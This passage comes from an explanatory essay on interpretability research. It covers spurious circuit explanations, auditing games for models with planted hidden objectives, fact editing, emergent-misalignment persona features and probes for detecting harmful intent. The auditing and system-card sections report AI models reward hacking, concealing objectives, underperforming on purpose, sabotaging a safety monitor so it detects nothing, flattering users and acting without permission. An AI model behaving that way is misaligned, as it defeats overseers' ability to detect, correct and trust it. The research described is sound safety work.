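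The test of whether a single feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession, did worse. An autoencoder with randomly fixed directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. An autoencoder for the smaller model had 73,728 features, and the test picked the one that best matched the concept, so a good match could arise by chance, as it did in the salmon. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders, and propose that any new design beat these partly random versions by a wide margin.

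### Several explanations that pass the same test

A null control can show that a method finds too much, but several explanations may also fit a trained network equally well. In the network with the two copying units, a circuit of A alone reproduces every output when a researcher sets B to zero. A circuit of B alone does the same when A is set to zero, and the circuit with both units also reproduces every output. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair and leaves A and B tied. Yet only the pair also predicts what happens when a researcher sets either unit to 1.

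Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations of a network that had learned XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to list every possible circuit and run each one with the rest of the network deleted. Of these circuits, 85 reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then assigned logical operations to the units in each of these circuits wherever their activity allowed, and found an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

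They published all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another network of the same size. Two of these show where the numbers come from. Both assign the same functions to four units in the hidden layers. The first unit computes "not both" and the second computes "neither". The third, P, is 1 unless "not both" is 1 and "neither" is 0. The fourth, Q, is 1 if either of the first two units is 1.

| Inputs | Not both | Neither | P | Q | Output |
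|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In one interpretation, the output is the opposite of P, and in the other, it is 1 only when Q is 1 and P is 0. Both rules give the right answer in every row, and they differ only when P and Q are both 0, which no input can produce. Forcing both units to 0 could show which rule describes the network better, since the first predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0. The count of 45,543 therefore includes many explanations that a further experiment could eliminate.

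Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, proposing an algorithm first and then looking for units that might carry out its steps. They copied activations between runs to check that the network responded as it would if it were using that algorithm. This stricter test still left 159 perfect matches between the first network and just two algorithms. Some of the rival algorithms they report are nearly the same. In the second network, for example, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" matched the same units, with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. But each algorithm also had more than one possible location, which swapping labels doesn't explain.

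The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but this effect levelled off after four operations. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

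These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not occur in larger networks. But they think anyone who believes it doesn't should show why. Their worry also has some theoretical support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods for matching algorithms to networks can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks. Copying activations between runs is therefore not enough to rule out a false explanation if the method can search too freely for matches.

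One reply is to choose the simplest explanation, but in these experiments simplicity didn't single one out. Another, which Méloux and colleagues take seriously, is that an explanation needn't be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. That works as long as the rival explanations imply the same result for whatever someone wants to do. In the network with two copying units, someone who believed that A was the whole circuit could predict every output correctly. But if they disabled A to stop the network from ever answering 1, its outputs wouldn't change, because B would still be working.

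## The repair test: diagnosing and fixing faults in language models

Lazebnik's test of understanding was repair, and stopping a network from giving a certain answer is a kind of repair. To repair a language model, someone has to notice that it does something wrong, find the cause, and change the model without damaging anything else. A method may help with only one of these tasks.

"Cause" can also mean either the training that led to the model's faulty behavior or the computation inside the model that now produces it. Interpretability researchers look for the computation, but a developer who knows only about the training can often fix the model by training it again on better examples.

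### Looking for a planted fault

Auditors of an ordinary model can't tell what they have missed. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore proposed auditing games, in which one group gives a model a fault and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. In the game they ran in 2025, the hidden objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

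Sparse autoencoders at first looked like the best tool. But Marks, one of the game's designers, later wrote in an online discussion that searching the model's training data by meaning instead of exact wording (semantic search) had proved a good alternative. Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than the designers had realised.

People can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic had AI agents replay it. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent, partly because a single agent tended to fixate on its first idea. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. In one run, an agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended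 bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be lower on other models.

AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model from confessing. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

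The agent could always talk to the model. The table gives the agent's average success with some of the additional tools. In the last three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of inputs for the agent.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| reports from an automated behavioural test | 30.9% |
| forcing the model's answer to begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
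| making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| making the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The honesty tool was the only one that acted on the model's internals. It used steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, to see how the model's behaviour changes. Models that the researchers steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

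Other internal tools did better on some models. When a model had learned the hidden behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing it, the five internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse when it used them. One hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI. In one set of 16 runs, the agent found it once by conversation alone and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. With two of the tools that only varied the model's inputs, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs.

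A correct clue didn't always lead to a diagnosis. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, a relevant clue, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. Like the groups of transistors in the chip's wiring diagram, these features were correct, but the investigator couldn't connect them to the rest. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may narrow the gap between finding a clue and reaching a diagnosis.

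The benchmark doesn't show that conversation is always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who couldn't inspect the models' internals failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own, because narrow training leaves recognisable traces in a model's activations.

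Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a simplified version of the behavioural audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher who didn't know which was which had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all five correctly, rating each saboteur more than 97 per cent likely to be one. In one conversation, a model was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor and made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists.

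On its own, the automated agent flagged only one saboteur. It had usually scored the individual conversations correctly, but averaging the scores obscured the evidence. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average rises by 20 × 8 / 2,100, or less than 0.1, which is easy to miss among models that also misbehave in other ways. The laboratory that pooled AM and FM radios lost information in the same way. Reading the worst conversations solved the problem without analyzing the models' internals, but the researchers hadn't trained these saboteurs to hide.

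### Internal analysis of released models

Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes sparse autoencoders and other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The tests as a whole showed that the model had become better at concealing sabotage and sometimes took risky actions on a computer without permission. Anthropic judged none of these problems serious enough to affect its assessment of whether to release the model.

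A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it, which would make the test results less reliable. The researchers therefore suppressed the internal representations associated with this recognition and repeated their behavioural audit. This led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other tests, according to the card as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

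Anthropic gives two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than ordinary tests suggest. Alternatively, noticing that a request looks like a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so suppressing that awareness damages a useful ability. Lesion experiments often have this problem, because a lesion can damage more than the function being studied. As thezvi remarks, it shouldn't be hard to find out which explanation is right. Researchers could repeat the experiment on misuse attempts by real users. If the second explanation is right, the suppression should make the model more cooperative with those attempts too.

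Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, contains a longer section on the model's internals. It examines the representations behind destructive actions, two cases of covering up wrongdoing, and unspoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic withheld this model from general release, but says this was largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, which was evident from its behavior without examining its internals.

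### Editing a stored fact

Researchers who edit facts in a language model know exactly what they want to change, so they only have to work out where to intervene and what else will change. The main result comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which asked whether the place where a fact seems to be stored is the best place to edit it. The models it studied are small by current standards.

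They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and notes the probability of "Seattle". They then add random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", which makes the model lose the answer. Finally, they restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and calculate

tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noised)) / (p(original) − p(noised)),

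where p is the probability of the right answer. In this example the original probability was 0.923 and the noised one 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect there would be 0.5, and the researcher would conclude that those layers carry much of the information.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer. They chose an early layer because tracing effects were largest there on average. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing effects predicted editing success for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The correlation was −0.13 at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

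These figures make the failure look somewhat worse than it is. ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the location of a fact to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They also checked whether an edit carried over to rewordings of the prompt and left similar facts alone. An edit that moves Paris to another country, for example, should leave Marseille in France. Location predicted success no better on these measures.

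Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds its answer over many layers, and that a change in one layer can override the others' contributions. Similarly, a technician can silence a radio's hum at the volume control, whichever earlier stage produces it. Finding where the hum starts is therefore a separate task from finding where one can stop it.

In many studies, researchers had used successful edits to confirm that they had found the right component. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success is weak evidence for any particular location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) returned to this problem. Causal tracing was still somewhat useful for editing, because it drew attention to the activity at the last word of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that word.

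### A feature that tracked the fault

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is a better case for internal analysis, because the researchers found a feature that tracked the fault across many models. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice, for instance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

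To find out what had changed inside, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features.

1. They ran the original and the retrained models on 44 test questions and measured how much each feature's average activity had risen.
2. They selected 1,000 features with large increases and steered the original model with each of them.
3. They kept the ten that made it misbehave most while its answers remained coherent, and checked that steering the other way improved the misaligned models.
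4. They read the texts that activated these ten features most strongly.

The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters, including villains, from its original training text. Training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model also picks up their other habits.

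A search of 2.1 million features might by luck find one that steers behaviour, but Wang and colleagues also had evidence that didn't depend on steering. The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they examined. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

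The explanation is still incomplete. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features reduced its accuracy. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of behaviour of any misaligned model. Wang and colleagues say that they have a limited understanding of how the features produce behaviour, and that improving it may require analysing circuits.

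Wang and colleagues repaired the model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code by training it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, only one ambiguous answer still counted as misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned, even though insecure code had caused the fault.

This procedure does not use the feature. Anyone who had noticed the bad answers could have tried more training on good examples without knowing that the model contained a toxic persona. But the feature made a second repair possible, since steering against it also suppressed the misbehaviour. It might also have helped someone notice the problem sooner. The feature was already clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, whereas the ordinary test detected no misalignment until 25 per cent of the health advice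 or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

This kind of early warning would be valuable, but the researchers already knew which fault to look for when they picked the feature. When they ranked features using only the training examples, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading that list might have become suspicious. Wang and colleagues don't know whether the next step, finding which features cause misbehaviour, would work without a known fault to test for.

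Both kinds of retraining nearly stopped the malicious answers, but the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A developer who checked only for malicious answers would have thought the two repairs equally good. Wang and colleagues suspect that retraining on an unrelated subject mainly stops the fault from spreading, while retraining on the original subject does more to undo it.

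### Cheaper ways to notice and fix a fault

Access to a model's internals can also be useful without an explanation of how they work. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes at detecting prompts with harmful intent. To make the task harder, they included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They then tested the detectors on new datasets and new jailbreaks, where they expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to do better than a probe that could use every number in the activations.

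The opposite happened. The ordinary probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9 per cent of the time, even on the new prompts. A detector based on one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples well. With around 20 features it fit them, but it was distinctly worse on the new prompts, partly because the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. An ordinary probe also did worse on the new prompts when it was given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals.

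The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because the autoencoder had helped improve the probe. One of the autoencoder's best features for separating the training examples responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The researchers removed this and similar differences before training the final probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws too. The same team's *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a good alternative.

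Marks objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a better detector, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether autoencoders find the right features. Marks also doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only to classify prompts. Both points are reasonable, and they make the result more relevant to the repair test, because the probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly although nobody had explained how the model represents that intent.

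Marks's own example of a repair that needs interpretability involves a classifier, trained on short biographies, that had come to rely on the person's gender. Researchers identified the features that looked related to gender and removed them, without labelled examples that separated gender from everything else. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still thinks the method could help where no such simpler fix exists.

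The fix for GPT-4o's sycophancy is the clearest case of a repair in a widely used product. The model had begun to flatter its users and agree with them to an extreme degree. According to Potts, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or a set of weights responsible. Potts, an interpretability researcher, says that a meaningful contribution from the field here would have been convincing evidence that it can help with safety.

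Anthropic has started to automate repairs of this sort. In March 2026 it introduced A3, an agent that retrains a model to correct safety failures, with little human help. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude trains other models to do better on public tests for common faults.

Retraining a sycophantic model is like replacing a burnt component in Lazebnik's radio. The fault was visible and the developers knew what a good answer looked like, so they could repair the model without a mechanistic explanation, just as doctors can use venetoclax without fully understanding how it works. A faulty model that behaves well whenever anyone tests it is harder to repair, like the radio with several mistuned parts. If its developers trained it on more good examples, they couldn't tell whether the fault was gone, because its answers had looked right before the retraining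 too.

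## How interpretability researchers have answered the critique

Some interpretability researchers cite the radio essay or the chip study, and others address the same problem without mentioning either. They broadly agree that a method can produce true findings that explain little, but they disagree about the remedy, partly because they want different kinds of understanding.

### Claims that could turn out false

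In online discussions, researchers have cited the chip study to explain why interpretability needs stricter habits than the rest of machine learning. Researchers can test a new training method on a public benchmark, and they soon drop it if the score doesn't rise. No score measures whether anyone has understood a network, so a plausible but mistaken account can last much longer. A benchmark made of networks with known workings, such as InterpBench, can catch many mistakes, but it can't replace careful experiments because nobody can be sure how closely those networks resemble ordinary ones.

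Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, make a similar case without discussing the radio or the chip. They think researchers rely too much on intuition, which can fail badly in systems with many dimensions. In their example, most values from a bell curve lie near the centre in one dimension, but hardly any do in a thousand. If a point has d independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its squared distance from the centre averages d. With 1,000 coordinates, almost every point lies in a thin shell about √1,000, or 32, from the centre.

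They accept intuition as a starting point but want researchers to turn it into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. They show how with four versions of a hypothesis, which the table paraphrases with a comment on each.

| Hypothesis | Comment |
|---|---|
| Selective neurons are the foundation of how the network works. | No result would clearly contradict it. |
| If selectivity matters, the network should contain selective neurons. | It could fail, but such neurons might exist without mattering. |
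| If the network needs selectivity for its best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. | It concerns causes, but doesn't predict which images will suffer. |
| Ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images with curves, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on directions across neurons, ablating such a direction should do more damage. | It predicts where the damage will occur, how it will vary, and which result would favour a rival hypothesis. |

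A transistor tuned to brightness satisfies the second hypothesis, and the Donkey Kong transistor satisfies the third, since disabling it stops the game. Only a prediction like the fourth, such as that the transistor will never matter to another game, would have exposed the mistake.

Leavitt and Morcos explain how to strengthen a claim, but researchers also need a way to come up with good claims. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, point out that neuroscientists faced this problem first. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits process speech, but they understood the parts of those circuits better only after someone proposed the steps that speech processing requires. Vilas and colleagues think interpretability researchers often stop too early as well, after finding a component that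 affects a behaviour but before explaining what the component does. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also borrows its framework from neuroscience.

Vilas and colleagues use factual recall as their example. They first define the task as completing a fact, given a subject, such as "France", and a relation, such as "capital". They then propose an algorithm in which the model raises the scores of words associated with the subject, with the relation, and with the two together, then adds the scores and picks the word with the highest total. If "France" adds 2 points to both "Paris" and "euro", and "capital" adds 2 to both "Paris" and "Berlin", then "Paris" wins with at least 4. Finally, they predict that if the model works this way, the weights in certain middle layers should contain patterns that respond to the subject, each paired with another pattern that raises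 the scores of the subject's attributes.

A researcher should then check that an untrained network doesn't satisfy the same prediction, and that no other plausible algorithm does. Vilas and colleagues call a test severe if it would probably expose the proposed mechanism as false when it is false. They suggest trying methods on systems whose design is already known, to see whether the methods can expose false mechanisms. Jonas and Kording had also recommended testing methods on known systems, though Vilas and colleagues don't cite them at this point.

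Starting from a theory works best when researchers already have a good idea of the possible algorithms, and they may find only what the theory describes. Vilas and colleagues reply that researchers who claim to have no theory still make assumptions when they choose which parts to study, and can't test the assumptions they haven't noticed. They also accept an explanation with gaps, as long as researchers treat it as a sketch to complete.

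By 2026 researchers had much better tools for intervening in networks, but Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that many causal claims still fell short of Leavitt and Morcos's standard. They want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they identify three common problems. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and several different features can produce the same effect. In one case they cite, researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not generalise to ordinary web text.

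The first of these failings isn't a good reason to reject a mechanism. Disabling the adder in the 6502 would disrupt every program that adds, yet the adder is a real part with a definite job. Similarly, a feature that affects several behaviours may have a general job. The failing is still a serious problem for someone who wants to remove one behaviour and leave the others alone, which is what Lee and colleagues have in mind when they discuss debugging.

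### Networks as a subject for natural science

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat biology as a model to follow. They compare their visualisations of networks to early microscopes, which changed what biologists studied as well as how clearly they saw it. They also recall that Theodor Schwann, a founder of cell theory, made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive, and the third turned out to be badly wrong. In the same spirit, they offer three bold claims: that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

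Their best evidence concerns curve detectors, units that respond to curved lines in the image classifier InceptionV1. They give seven arguments that these units really detect curves:

- Images that a program generates to excite the units contain curves.
- The photographs that excite the units most contain curves.
- Artificial images of curves excite them, while straight lines and sharp corners don't excite them strongly.
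- When someone slowly rotates a picture, one unit stops responding and the unit for the next orientation starts.
- The weights leading into the units describe a way to build a curve from lines and simpler curves.
- The later units that use them detect things with curves, such as circles and spirals.
- When the researchers set all the weights of a new curve detector by hand, it behaved much like the original.

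Jonas and Kording had only one kind of evidence for their tuned transistors. The last three arguments are especially valuable because they connect a unit to its inputs, its uses and a working copy, which the chip results did not do. The interpretability researchers admit that they don't understand many of the smaller weights and can't rule out a rare second cause of the unit's activity.

Kästner and Crook also defend this approach without discussing either critique. They emphasise that the investigators considered the rival explanation that the units recognise a few particular curved objects. The investigators rejected it because the units still responded when the colour and filling of the shapes changed. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the investigators could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Kästner and Crook regard the handmade copy as a severe test of that description.

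Their other example is a prediction about behaviour. The image model CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary tests hadn't led anyone to expect this. Researchers then found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other images. They learned this without a complete account of CLIP.

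Kästner and Crook consider the objection that biologists don't fully understand brains either, so their strategies may not be worth copying. They reply with the argument from access, and add that developers can choose to build networks that are easier to study. For example, Lee and colleagues describe networks that have to make their decisions using concepts chosen by experts. In 2020 Koh and colleagues reported that such a network judged knee arthritis from X-rays significantly better when experts could correct it. But experts have to choose the concepts again for each task, and sometimes for each dataset.

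A stronger objection is that curves are an unusually easy case. An experimenter can draw a curve at any angle, but can't as easily produce every degree of an abstract property such as dishonesty. Olah and colleagues also found a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit with five such meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Their confidence that the typical unit or direction is understandable is based on thousands of hours studying one kind of network, which is weaker evidence about language models.

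### The biology of a language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the biological approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute model that approximately reproduces the original's activity, using 30 million features in place of many of its units. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how these features influence one another and the answer. Each graph also includes terms for the activity the features fail to reproduce, and the researchers can't interpret those terms.

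In one example, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

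This is much better evidence than any of the lesions in the chip study provided, because the graph implied a particular new answer and the experiment produced it. The experiment also shows that the model goes through an intermediate step, although the graph contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. It doesn't show how the weights store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

The researchers' way of intervening guarantees that some effects in earlier layers will match the graph, so a match in those layers is not evidence for the graph. They therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's answers. They also chose the labels and groups of features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

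"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and the paper says that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It defends them as existence proofs. It also argues that biologists needed descriptive science before they could make many conceptual breakthroughs, and that the best test of an interpretability tool, as of a microscope, is what people discover with it.

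An existence proof is a reasonable goal, and Lazebnik's biologists would have been much better off with a few well-tested accounts of parts of the radio. But the researchers themselves decided which insights were satisfying, just as Jonas and Kording judged their own results. The examples also can't show how common a mechanism is. In a study of rhyming poems, the researchers found that features for the rhyming word were active before the model began the line in only about half the poems. They don't know whether the model didn't plan the rhyme in the other half or planned it in a way their features missed.

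Lindsey and colleagues compare themselves to biologists, and Olah has since asked neuroscientists for help. Cosyne, the largest conference in computational neuroscience, invited Olah to give a keynote in 2026. According to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Olah argued by video link that language models are easier to study than brains, so people who can't understand the models probably can't understand brains either. The attendee, not Olah, connected the talk to the radio and microprocessor papers, and answered "Maybe?" to whether a neuroscientist could understand a chatbot.

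The attendee thought Olah's arguments were correct but suited to a different audience. Many scientists who wanted to study intelligence in general have moved to AI, while those who remain in neuroscience often want to understand animals. An openly hostile question received applause. Olah's comparison is plausible about access, but it doesn't show that either field's methods will work on the other's systems.

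### Usefulness as the test

According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful intent. Later that year, its researchers adopted what they called "pragmatic" interpretability, in which they judge a method by whether it helps solve a specific problem.

This approach is attractive because it gives researchers a score. The comparison with ordinary probes was valuable because it could have shown that the autoencoders were worse. Someone who had only read the autoencoder's feature labels might have kept believing it was the better tool. A score also lets researchers find out whether a method works before they settle what a feature is.

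Olah and colleagues had anticipated this approach and weren't satisfied with it. Dynamically Typed's *Distill* quotes a passage in which they describe two common proposals for evaluating interpretability. Researchers from machine learning often want a benchmark, while those who study how people use computers want to test the methods on users. Olah and colleagues objected that such standards reward useful methods, whereas researchers in a natural science should test whether their claims are true. A method can be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong.

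A usefulness test also requires a problem that researchers can already score. They can count how many harmful prompts a probe catches because they have labelled the prompts, but they can't do this for a fault that nobody has noticed. Predicting a network's behaviour isn't always useful either, because a developer can usually run the network to see its answer. An explanation adds most when someone can't run the relevant test, for example because the model would detect that it was being tested, but that is also when the explanation is hardest to check.

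### Patterns across many units

Hendrycks and Hiscott think searching for mechanisms in large networks is a mistake, though they don't mention the radio or the chip. They regard these networks as complex systems, in which many weak connections produce behaviour that the parts don't show on their own. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't add up the contribution of every neuron.

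They also doubt that a short explanation could capture everything a large model does, because if it could, no one would need a model that large. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. A summary could leave out the rare cases, but those are often the dangerous ones, and many of the model's parameters may be there to handle them.

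As evidence, they cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. When they slightly changed the task's format, the components did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved too.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many units. In a simple version, researchers collect a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it answers dishonestly, and subtract one average from the other:

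d = (average activations when honest) − (average activations when dishonest).

Researchers can then use d to detect dishonesty or to make the model more honest by steering it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest and harder to attack, and have removed dangerous knowledge from them. They also note that removing whole layers often changes a model's overall behaviour very little, which suggests to them that the model's organisation matters more than any single component.

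Analysing many units at once doesn't by itself answer the chip critique. Jonas and Kording applied matrix factorisation to every transistor, but they needed their knowledge of the chip to name the resulting signals, and the names didn't explain how the chip computes.

Representation engineering improves on that analysis in two ways. Researchers choose the concept beforehand, so they don't have to guess what a pattern means, and they can change the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. But if someone had subtracted the chip's average activity before dark pixels from its average activity before bright ones, the result would have included everything else that differed between the two stages of the game. Similarly, if a model's honest answers are shorter than its dishonest ones, d will partly represent length. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the two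 sets of answers and testing d on new ones.

Even a pattern that passes these tests may let researchers control a model without explaining how it works. They can make the model more honest by adding d without knowing how it produces lies, much as a listener can turn up the volume without understanding an amplifier. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept this because they think safety doesn't require a mechanistic explanation. Their position is coherent, but it makes them depend on behavioural tests to find out whether the change worked as intended.

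The contrast between the two camps is also smaller than it seems. The features that Lindsey and colleagues use can involve many units, and Leavitt and Morcos had already urged researchers in 2020 to study patterns across many units. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as a form of mechanistic interpretability, because its users also look for the parts of a network that matter for a function. They think it differs from other mechanistic interpretability mainly in which parts it studies.

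### Understanding how the network learned

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, cite the chip study, which Kording had run with Jonas, and suggest that researchers might try to understand trained networks as they would a microprocessor. But they doubt that this will produce a compact explanation. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people who read the code understand it, but nobody can say in comparable detail how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

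They explain the difference by how far one can compress a skill. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without ever losing, although there are 255,168 possible games. In Go, they estimate that a player might reasonably encounter 100 possibilities at each of 800 moves, which gives

100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰

games. A rule that excludes half of them leaves about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷, so learning the rule makes hardly any difference. Books of advice about Go do contain useful rules, but a player needs a great many of them to become unbeatable.

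Ordinary knowledge is also hard to reduce to a short principle. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song mentions red ones. No short principle implies these facts, so a network that has learned them must store them somehow. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend explaining a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule, which fit on a few pages and which engineers can use to build other networks. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists should likewise ask how a brain learns to work instead of how it works.

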